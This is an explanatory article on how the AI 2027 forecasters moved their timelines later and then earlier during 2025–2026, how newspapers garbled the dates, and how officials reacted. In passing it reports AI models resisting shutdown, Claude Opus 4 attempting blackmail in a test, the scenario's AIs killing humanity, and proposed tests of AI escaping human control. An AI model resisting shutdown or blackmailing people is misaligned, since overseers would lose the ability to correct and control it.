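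In November 2026 the group changed its main milestone again, to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. It is harder to reach than the AC, because the AIs must also be good at deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean. In August, Kokotajlo had given the SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November forecast puts it in 2027, so his date became earlier by about a year or more in less than three months. His August median for the AC was also in 2027, so comparing the forecasts for the two main milestones doesn't show this change.

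Since August 2026 the forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The AI Futures Project's earlier notes implied that its dates allowed for such slowdowns, but the group admitted that its forecasters had not thought much about them and that some had assumed there would be none.

So no fixed adjustment converts the older dates to the new basis. The difference could be large, since in the earlier worked example a 25% chance of a five-year interruption moved the median by more than a year and a half. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AC medians moved by only five to seven months between April and August 2026, and some of that change may come from the new condition.

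### Why the dates moved later in 2025

Lifland and Jurkovic revised their timelines model in May 2025, a month after launch. In June a pseudonymous writer called titotal published a long critique of the model. One of its main targets was the curve in which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and later ones shorten in this way, all the doublings together take at most 45 months, however many there are. Starting from early 2025, AIs would be able to do tasks of any length, even a million years, by about the end of 2028. The starting point hardly matters either. If the best AI of early 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, it would have needed six more doublings to reach Lifland's ten-year target, but these would have added only four months. The forecast is a weak extrapolation because it depends so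 little on what AI can do today.

Lifland had given this curve a 45% chance, so the objection did not apply to all of his simulations. He agreed with some of titotal's criticisms and promised to change the write-up, but still disagreed about method. Separately, fixing an error in the code made the model's date about nine months later.

By July Lifland had moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033. He gave two reasons, the corrections to the model and "downlift". The second presumably refers to METR's finding that month that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks in their own open-source projects when they used AI. That finding mattered because, in the model, AI speeds up research well before it can replace the researchers. The coding error alone would explain less than half of Lifland's two-year move.

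Kokotajlo changed his date in August, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2025) explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. If that had worked very well, by August AIs might have been completing eight-hour tasks half the time.

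The length of task that AIs could handle had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. The 2025 rate almost exactly matched the 4.5-month doubling time that Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed, so AI was keeping up with their trend. But neither the extra training nor GPT-5 had produced a large jump, and Greenblatt judged progress to be somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. Much faster progress now seemed less likely, so a forecaster who had been counting on that chance had reason to move to a later date.

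By November Kokotajlo was giving his date as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". He thought events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland moved his date to 2035 that month because of early results from the new AI Futures Model.

In that model, which the group released on 31 December, full automation of coding comes three to five years later than in the old one. The AI Futures Project attributed a large part of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. For example, if the remaining work would take six years without AI, help that makes research 1.5 times as fast on average cuts the wait to four years, while help that makes it 1.1 times as fast cuts it only to about five and a half.

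The model's dates moved further than Lifland's because his median for the superhuman coder, 2030, was already later than the old model's. He wrote in August 2026 that he was glad he had chosen a later date, and that 2030 now looked closer to the truth.

In January 2026 he also adjusted the new model's dates, moving the AC about a year and a half later and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model made the later stages too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Together, these changes cut the time from the AC to TED-AI from about six years to three.

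### The reversal in April 2026

On 2 April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that over the previous three to five months, AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than it had expected. METR's updated task-length measurements showed a faster trend, and newly tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up with it. In December, Kokotajlo and Lifland had both thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at four months and Lifland at 4.5.

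Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an AC would need to complete with 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

Assuming a constant doubling time gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. Ten doublings take 55 months at the old pace and 40 at Kokotajlo's new one, a reduction of 15 months. The lower bar removes about 1.6 doublings, or another six months. In the real model the doublings can speed up, which makes these reductions smaller, and his AC median moved by about a year and a half.

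The evidence is better for the change in pace than for the change in how long a task an AC must be able to do. METR measures the pace, at least for its own set of tasks. Nobody can measure the required task length, and Kokotajlo changed his estimate of it by a factor of three after seeing one impressive model.

Commercial evidence pointed the same way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner than the group did and kept saying so in private. It also drew on Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which compared the pace of real events with the story's.

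The two men's forecasts for the AC were still two years apart after these changes. When a reader asked why, the AI Futures Project named several model inputs, listing first the half-month difference in their doubling times.

### New ways to date the Automated Coder

By August the group was openly dissatisfied with basing its forecasts on task length. It was unclear what task length corresponded to an AC, or whether any finite length did, and people disagreed strongly about how much the trend would speed up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore added two other ways to estimate the date.

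The method the authors liked best uses **coding uplift**, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters track uplift minus one and assume it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

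This avoids guessing at the length of a task, but the present uplift is hard to estimate. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, which is probably too high because people tend to overrate the help they get. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 1.2 puts the AC in about May 2029, while an uplift of 4 puts it in autumn 2027. The doubling time is also uncertain. The staff surveys suggested about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model, but Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgment.

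The other new method uses revenue. The leading developer's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first had an AC. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the forecasters expected growth to slow soon and used five- to sevenfold as their estimate of the current rate.

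The full model combines all three methods, with the most weight on uplift. The methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo said made him somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for each method. The AI Futures Project conceded that its forecasters might unconsciously have picked numbers that confirmed their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results first. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before settling on his own numbers.

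The August forecasts for the AC show how much the forecasters still disagreed:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Brendan Halstead helped build the model but was not an author of AI 2027. In his first published forecast, he gave a 60% chance of an AC by January 2030 because he thought the model's 70% was too confident.

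Since December, Lifland had moved his median about two and a half years earlier. His 10th percentile was still in mid-2027, so he did not think a very early date was any more likely than before.

### The November 2026 forecast

The next change was much larger. On 5 November METR published an assessment of progress at Anthropic, after eleven weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that, by METR's main estimate, the combined test score of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about how hard the tests are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

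Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. They attributed to AI roughly 80% of a total increase of 0.9 times the historical rate, which is about 0.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of this much acceleration by November at less than 4%, and the AI 2027 scenario does not reach it until about April 2027.

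The update's six authors, including Kokotajlo and Dean, all now expected the SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. If that range spans their individual estimates, at least one of them had a median of 2027 for AGI, the median Kokotajlo had given up in February 2025.

They reached the SAR date in several ways:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
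|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AIs' research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help with research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |

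The earliest date deserves the least trust. Under Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of the simulations were consistent with what METR seemed to have found. Keeping only those runs means relying on the model's most extreme cases just after it failed an important test. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main result.

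The methods that extend recent trends are simpler, and most of them also give 2027. They are cautious in one respect, because they do not assume that automation will speed up progress any further. But they all rely on data from a short period, and much of the evidence comes from one company.

Outsiders can check only part of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR wrote that most of the material bearing on its central conclusions had been removed. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) noted that a published curve supports the 1.9 estimate, but that there is much less public evidence for AI's 80% share.

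Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argued that Anthropic had probably also given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but had not ruled out this increase in experimental compute. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

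Tadepalli also doubted the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported, which had reached twelvefold in October. Even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues, which by his calculation implies a speed-up of only about 1.3. That figure probably understates AI's total help, because OpenAI's question compared its newest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with having no AI, but it is still far below seven.

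These objections weaken the 1.7 estimate more than they weaken the trend in test scores. If extra computing power caused much of the acceleration, the SAR could still arrive in 2027, but only if Anthropic can keep adding computing power at that rate.

The forecast for TED-AI also assumes that an AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at nearly everything else. Tadepalli pointed out that people who forecast later dates usually dispute this assumption, because they expect a shortage of data from other fields to hold AI back. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds.

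The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a position between the two. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were reacting to METR's report because they had ignored months of similar statements from Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Futures Project had at least been moving its dates earlier since April, though by much less than in November.

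## How did newspapers report the change of dates?

On 6 January 2026, six days after the AI Futures Project released its new model, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Other outlets soon followed, and most of them also compared 2027 with 2034. The forecasters had moved their dates later, but by no more than half of that seven-year gap.

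### The Guardian's dates

The Irish Examiner also ran the Guardian's text, under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The article opens by reporting that Kokotajlo "has rolled back his timeline for AI doom" because AI will take longer than he first predicted to code on its own. According to the Guardian, his team had named 2027 as the year of "fully autonomous coding" but now expected it in the early 2030s, and had set 2034 as the "new horizon" for superintelligence.

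The 2027 date was the authors' modal year, the one they had once thought most likely. According to the AI Futures Project, reporters took the other two dates from the new model's website, which at the time first showed visitors a single run with every input set to Lifland's median. If that is right, the Guardian compared the team's earlier modal year with one model run based on the estimates of Lifland, who expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did.

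The 2034 date wasn't Lifland's forecast either. His median for AGI that month was January 2035. By the group's definitions, superintelligence can't come before AGI, so his median for superintelligence must have been 2035 or later.

The Guardian's headline was about when AI might destroy humanity, but the new forecast gives no date for that, as the article noted further down. AI 2027 gave one, mid-2030, because it told a story and needed an ending. The new forecast models when AI will reach certain abilities, which doesn't require such a date, so leaving it out was not a change of mind.

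The rest of the article supplied much of what the opening left out. The Guardian reported that the team had called 2027 a "most likely" guess and that some members had longer timelines. "Some" was an understatement, because the authors' own medians, as far as they had disclosed them, were all later than 2027, although one of the team's two models had given a median of 2027 at launch. The Guardian also quoted Kokotajlo's post on X that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". But in the text that the Irish Examiner printed, the quotation stops just before he gives his current date, around 2030. If that date had appeared next to 2034, a careful reader might have noticed that the two dates came from different forecasts.

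The Guardian was reporting a real change, since Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their timelines later over the previous year. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, told the newspaper that many other people had done the same.

### How the story spread

eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gave the same dates the next day. Both cited the same outside experts as the Guardian, and eWeek's quotation from Murray made the same point as the Guardian's in different words. The two articles were probably rewrites of the Guardian's, so they don't count as separate readings of the forecast.

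Each rewrite added errors. In the scenario, AI kills humanity in mid-2030, but TechCentral.ie put this in "the mid-2030s", which could mean five years later. At eWeek, the writer was trying to add a caveat when she reported Kokotajlo as saying that 2027 had been "only a central estimate" and not a certainty. He had written that the team's timelines were longer than 2027. A central estimate usually means a median or a mean, so a reader of eWeek would conclude that his median had been 2027.

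The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* puts the caveats much closer to the top. Its third paragraph describes 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding, and it includes Kokotajlo's "around 2030". But it presents his X post as an explanation of the update from the end of December, although he wrote the post in November, before the model came out.

The Independent also reported "about a three-year delay", with superintelligence now due in 2034. But the article puts superintelligence in 2027 in the original scenario, so a three-year delay would move it to 2030. The three years probably come from the AI Futures Project's comparison of its old and new models, in which full automation of coding moved by three to five years. If so, The Independent combined a delay that was close to like-for-like with a date from a different comparison.

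The business magazine Inc got the most wrong. Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the story's race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and the AIs don't kill anyone until two and a half years later. Sheridan also wrote that the authors were "going back on their predictions" and that Kokotajlo now didn't know if or when AI would destroy humanity. The Guardian had mentioned only that the new forecast gave no date for the destruction of humanity, and Inc presented this as an admission by Kokotajlo.

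### Were the authors' complaints fair?

The AI Futures Project replied with a post asking readers not to assume that the articles described its views accurately. It made three complaints:

- Some articles implied that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027.
- Some compared the old modal year with a date from the new model run on median inputs, or with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- Some presented the website's default dates, which used Lifland's settings, as Kokotajlo's view.

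The texts of the three articles mostly support the complaints, though not always against the outlets that the group named:

| Article | Confidence in 2027 | Old mode against new model run | Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian, as printed in the Irish Examiner | In the opening, with a caveat later | Yes | Implied |
| The Independent | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Inc, by Sheridan | Yes | Not exactly, since April 2027 was nobody's modal date | Yes, outright |

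The group accused the Guardian and Inc, but not The Independent, of implying confidence. The accusation is right about Inc and half right about the Guardian. The Guardian's article includes the phrase "most likely", but it opens with what Kokotajlo "initially predicted", and anyone who read only the opening would have no reason to think he had ever been unsure.

The group's list of offenders for the third complaint is odd because it includes the Guardian and The Independent but omits Inc, where Sheridan explicitly wrote that Kokotajlo now forecasts superintelligence in 2034. The Independent attributed that date to the group's modeling and reported Kokotajlo's own date separately, so its report is the easiest of the three to defend.

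The group also complained about the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post, but quoted neither. The Mirror's headline, "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity", partly supports the point about confidence. Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder alone was then more than 50 years wide.

According to the AI Futures Project, the Post compared the old mode (the most likely date, 2027) both with the new model's dates and with the medians that Kokotajlo had given on X. The second comparison is the least harmful of all these mistakes, because going from 2027 to "around 2030" gives a delay of three years, only slightly more than the real one.

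### How far did the dates really move?

A fair comparison of the old and new forecasts uses the same forecaster, milestone and statistic. The median date for AGI is the best choice because the group has published it for both Kokotajlo and Lifland at both times. Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved about three and a half, from 2031 to January 2035.

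The rest of the reported seven-year shift came from switching between numbers. The table shows how many years each part contributed to the move from 2027 to 2034. If a forecast is known only to the year, the table uses the middle of that year.

| Part of the reported seven years | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from 2027 instead of his old AGI median | 1 | 4 |
| Real change in his AGI median | 2.5 | 3.5 |
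| Ending at the model's 2034 for superintelligence instead of his new AGI median | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 7 | 7 |

Nearly all of the exaggeration in Lifland's case comes from measuring his delay from the mode. His median was never close to 2027, so four years of the apparent delay already existed when the scenario came out. His last figure is negative because the model's date for superintelligence was earlier than his own date for AGI.

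But the headlines were about Kokotajlo, and confusing the mode with the median added only one year to the reported delay in his forecast. Mistaking a superintelligence date calculated with Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's new AGI date added another three and a half years. Some of the gap between those two dates would remain with Kokotajlo's own settings, because superintelligence comes after AGI, but none of it reflects a change of mind.

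The Guardian's main claim was about coding, and its new date of "early 2030s" didn't match Kokotajlo's view either. His median for the Automated Coder in January 2026 was late 2029, and only Lifland's forecast fits the Guardian's date.

Two and a half years was still a large change for someone with such an early date. If Kokotajlo had kept his median of 2028, AGI would have been about two and a half years away in January 2026. His new median put it almost five years away, about twice as far. Lifland's wait was about 60% longer than if he hadn't changed his forecast. "AI expert delays timeline" was therefore accurate but incomplete, and the change would still have been newsworthy with the right numbers.

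### How the authors contributed to the confusion

On 6 January, a reporter who knew that 2027 had been the mode would have had trouble finding a new mode to compare it with. The AI Futures Project conceded that the matter was "tricky", because it had not given much prominence to either its old medians or its new modal year. The new dates on the model's website were the easiest to find.

The group noted in the top left corner of its site that the dates shown used Lifland's settings. But Kokotajlo leads the group, was the scenario's lead author and is by far its best-known forecaster. A journalist who saw a date for superintelligence on the site would naturally assume it was Kokotajlo's. After the articles appeared, the group changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

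Six weeks before the Guardian article, the group added a note to the scenario's foreword to explain that 2027 was the modal year and that the medians were later, but it did not give the median dates. Kokotajlo gave his current date in an X post, which both the Guardian and The Independent quoted.

Hurried journalists were not alone in getting the numbers wrong. The group mentioned that other readers also had trouble following how its views and models had changed. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo at length for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from AI. The episode notes give his median for superintelligence at the time of publication as 2027. The group's own record gives his median for AGI as 2028, and his median for superintelligence would have been no earlier. Rodriguez knew the field well and was talking to Kokotajlo directly, so she was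 unlikely to be careless or hostile. The error must therefore be partly due to how the group presented its dates.

The group wrote to the general contact address of each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that there was anything wrong with its article. The group didn't name it. The denial is easier to understand if it came from a paper like the Guardian or The Independent, which had called 2027 the most likely year and had copied 2034 correctly from the forecasters' website. Every number in such an article has a source, and the error is in comparing them. A reader on an online forum suggested writing directly to the reporters and their editors, which would probably have worked better.

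### Did launch coverage mention the later dates?

At least one major outlet had published Kokotajlo's later date eight months earlier. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him for the podcast *Interesting Times*. Douthat said in his introduction that by 2027, the year in the title, "some kind of machine god may be with us", but Kokotajlo told him during the interview that his estimate was more like 2028.

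Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, like the Guardian article, gave the title year first and the later date further in. But the introduction used the word "may", and Kokotajlo himself gave listeners a number. Anyone writing in January 2026 about a delay could have found the date he started from in the transcript.

Shorter pieces were more likely to leave out the later date. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* summarised worries about AI, from models resisting shutdown to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail in a test. Its headline put the apocalypse three years too early, since people in the scenario are still alive in 2029. The year in the title had therefore already been attached to the wrong event, and Inc's claim about the end of the world in 2027 was not entirely new. Because The Week's headline was a question, it didn't commit anyone to a forecast that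 could later be called wrong.

### Who reported that the dates had moved closer again?

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates about a year and a half earlier, in an update subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Far fewer people heard about this change than about the previous delay. None of the newspapers that had reported the delay seems to have given the reversal similar attention, and the coverage came mainly from small websites about AI.

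Two articles reported the numbers better. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* gave Kokotajlo's old and new medians for the Automated Coder, then Lifland's, so it compared each forecaster only with himself and used the same milestone and statistic for both. Smith's *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding* also correctly identified the figure as Kokotajlo's median. The site that published Smith's article, gentic.news, labeled it as AI-generated, and it had eight views three hours after publication.

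The small sites had an easier task because they could copy Kokotajlo's old and new medians from a single sentence near the top of the April update. In January, the two medians were in different places, and the most visible date was someone else's.

Larger outlets were still interested in the group. In July Axios' *First look* (2026) had early access to the group's next big publication, a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040. But a forecast moving a year and a half closer is a less obvious news story than a famous doomsayer appearing to back down. The January story also fit a wider account of AI falling short of what was promised, which the April one contradicted.

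The wrong version of the delay was still circulating after the forecasters had reversed most or all of it. On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. The Guardian had attached 2027 to coding and 2034 to superintelligence, and had called neither date a median. Voss attached both dates to AGI and called them medians, which simplified the story but made every part of it false. Kokotajlo's actual median was back to about mid-2029 by April 2026.

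Voss's article also used the date as evidence, alongside a March 2025 survey and a 2024 remark by François Chollet, the creator of a well-known AI benchmark. In the survey, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought it unlikely that scaling up current methods would lead to AGI. Chollet had said that the focus on language models had held the field back by five to ten years. Readers would have thought that Kokotajlo had recently come to share this view. Four weeks later, he and his colleagues announced that they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

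The Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered that announcement within two days. In its headline, it said the former OpenAI researcher had changed his tune, much as eWeek had described him as "backpedaling" in January, when the dates moved in the opposite direction. The article correctly gave Kokotajlo's earlier forecast as a 50% chance. It also quoted his reaction on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

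But according to the summary published with the article, the forecast had moved forward by five months. That number came from a different comparison, in which Lifland and colleagues calculated in their update that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario if METR's estimate was right. Kokotajlo's forecast for the superhuman AI researcher had moved by a year or more. Whoever wrote the summary had mistaken the scenario's timetable for the authors' previous forecast, as several newspapers did in January, and this time the mistake made the change look smaller than it was.

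## Did policymakers and commentators take 2027 as a firm prediction?

Few officials have mentioned AI 2027 in public, and those who have said almost nothing about its date. Commentators were more likely to treat 2027 as the authors' firm forecast, although some of the critics who read it most closely knew that the median dates were later and still thought the forecast too early.

A politician who mentions the scenario may not remember its dates. One who remembers them may not believe them, and one who believes them may not change any policy as a result. For officials the evidence is thin, and most of it shows only whether they knew of the scenario:

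| Speaker | Date | Reference to AI 2027 | Year given for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD Vance, US vice president | May 2025 | Yes, but not by name | None |
| David Sacks, then White House AI adviser | August 2025 | None by name | None |
| Sriram Krishnan, White House policy adviser | November 2025 | Yes, according to the critic Gary Marcus | Unclear |
| Lord Pitkeathley, member of the UK House of Lords | January 2026 | Yes, by name | None |
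| Lord Leong, UK minister | February 2026 | None | 2030 |

### What Vance took from it

Vance is the scenario's best-known reader. Ross Douthat interviewed him at the US embassy in Rome in May 2025, shortly after interviewing Kokotajlo. They talked mostly about immigration, but Mowshowitz quoted the part on AI at length in his newsletter *AI #117*. While listing dangers such as the collapse of cybersecurity and AI interfering with communications in space, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He named neither the paper nor the guest, but he almost certainly meant AI 2027 and Kokotajlo.

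Vance did not mention 2027 or any other year in these remarks. He came closest when he said that people could wake up "very soon" in a world without cybersecurity. On the economy, he expected "a relatively slow pace of change". He pointed out that there are more bank tellers today than before the cash machine, and thought AI might let truck drivers sleep more and earn more. In the scenario, AI is replacing white-collar workers by mid-2027, and someone who accepted that timetable would be unlikely to call the pace slow. But Vance may have thought that powerful AI could come soon and that the economy would take years to absorb it.

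Vance also said he had not listened to the podcast, so he did not hear Kokotajlo tell Douthat that his estimate was more like 2028. He would not have learned this from the headline on the printed version of Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), which was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Unless someone told him about the later medians, he would have had to find them in the scenario's footnotes or supplements.

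Commentators disagree about whether AI 2027 affected what Vance would do. When Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. SE Gyges, who wrote the critical essay *AGI: Probably Not 2027*, argued in a LessWrong discussion, *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, that the scenario had therefore "failed completely" to make Vance take a pause seriously. Gyges thought most readers took it as a warning about competition with China, because the arms race drives so much of the plot. Another commenter thought that getting a vice president even to consider a pause was a great success for any piece of writing. Mowshowitz also found the answer much better than he had expected.

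Neither side has much evidence. Douthat brought up the pause, so Vance's willingness to discuss it is only weak evidence that he got the idea from the scenario. But as the commenter noted, the US government had been competing with China for more than a decade, and Vance would probably have raised China without reading the scenario. Without a record of his earlier views on a pause, the interview can't show whether AI 2027 influenced him, or in which direction. The dispute also has little to do with the date, since the same arms race could happen in 2032.

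### Sacks and the fast takeoff

David Sacks wrote in an August 2025 post that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He argued that instead the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming specialized. Fortune (2025) reported that he called this situation "Goldilocks". The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the post as *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

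The description fits the plot of AI 2027, but it fits older accounts of an intelligence explosion just as well, and Sacks named neither the scenario nor a year in this argument. His timing also suggests that he was not relying on the scenario's dates. If companies were still overtaking one another in August 2025, a takeoff had not begun, but AI 2027 doesn't have one beginning by then either. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress only 50% faster in early 2026, and the explosion comes in 2027.

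### Lawmakers heard 2027 from AI companies

The US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI on 25 June 2025, less than three months after the scenario appeared. According to the committee's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate a rogue AI army. Neither his opening statement nor the chairman's mentioned AI 2027. Thomas Mahnken, a defense analyst, told the committee that AI's development was difficult or impossible to predict.

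Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, was more worried about superintelligence but equally unwilling to give a date. He told the committee that nobody knew when AGI might arrive, and that people in San Francisco increasingly expected it "sooner than anyone is prepared for". He asked Congress to set up a classified program to test whether AI systems could escape human control or serve as weapons, a request that makes sense whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2037.

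Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was the witness who did give a date. He described powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a data center and said it "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027", according to Mowshowitz's account of the hearing in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Early 2027 is about when the superhuman coder arrives in the AI 2027 scenario, and nothing comparable happens in the scenario as early as late 2026.

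Another House committee received similar dates in writing. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quoted the heads of three AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during the president's term, which ends in January 2029, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away.

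A legislator who came to expect this kind of AI in 2027 could therefore have got the year from Anthropic without hearing of Kokotajlo. Amodei's phrase "most likely" is also open to the same misreading as the scenario's title. It could mean that 2026–27 is more probable than any other two-year period, or that the AI will probably have arrived by the end of 2027.

### The House of Lords

In Britain, Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town mentioned the scenario in Parliament on 22 January 2026, sixteen days after the Guardian's article about the delay. He referred to "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027" and asked how the government was preparing, but gave no date for those risks (Hansard, 2026). Lord Leong replied by describing the work of the government's AI Security Institute and did not mention the scenario.

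Another peer, Baroness Ritchie, asked when the government would legislate on superintelligence. Lord Leong defended the existing approach, which leaves AI to each sector's regulators, and offered no timetable. He did not treat 2027 as a deadline, whatever he thought of AI 2027.

Twelve days later, on 3 February 2026, Baroness Berger asked Lord Leong directly when superintelligence would arrive. He said this was a matter of considerable debate and that some experts, whom he did not name, believed AI "could exceed human capabilities by 2030" (Hansard). That date matches the one Kokotajlo was giving at the time, but many other people were also saying 2030.

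### The exchange of November 2025

In November 2025 a chart circulated showing AI progress below the scenario's curve. Kokotajlo agreed on X that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. He added that the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 at publication, and that his own estimate was now around 2030. Others asked why the scenario was still called AI 2027.

The chart and Kokotajlo's reply were about different things. The chart compared real AI progress with the scenario, and the gap was still small. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's numerical predictions in February 2026, they found that AI had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, after more data came in. Even at 65%, AI in late November 2025 was less than three months behind the scenario, which began in April of that year.

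Kokotajlo's date, by contrast, was about three years later than the year in the title, though one year of that gap already existed before publication. Anyone who saw the chart next to "around 2030" could easily have concluded that the AGI forecast had slipped three years in under eight months.

Krishnan, then a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods", according to Marcus in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. If this account is accurate, Krishnan is the only official in the table who seems to have read 2027 as a promise. But the quoted phrase is Marcus's, and Marcus had opposed the scenario from the start. Krishnan could also have held the forecasters to a date he never believed, so his anger doesn't show whether he had expected AGI in 2027.

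On 22 November the AI Futures Project added its clarifying note to the scenario's foreword, with a link to the authors' latest forecasts, but did not change the title.

### Did the date shape American policy?

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that current AI methods will not lead to AGI, made the strongest claim about the scenario's influence. He wrote that the United States had built its entire national policy around the idea that AGI was close. As far as he could tell, the White House took its cues from a group of popular podcasts, which had embraced AI 2027 and refused to let him reply. He added that many of the scenario's talking points had since turned up in Washington.

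Marcus had reason to think that people in the White House knew of the scenario, since Vance had read it and Krishnan was following the argument about it. But the two officials whose views are easiest to check, Vance and Sacks, did not expect the future it described. Vance expected slow economic change, and Sacks had publicly rejected a rapid takeoff three months before Marcus wrote.

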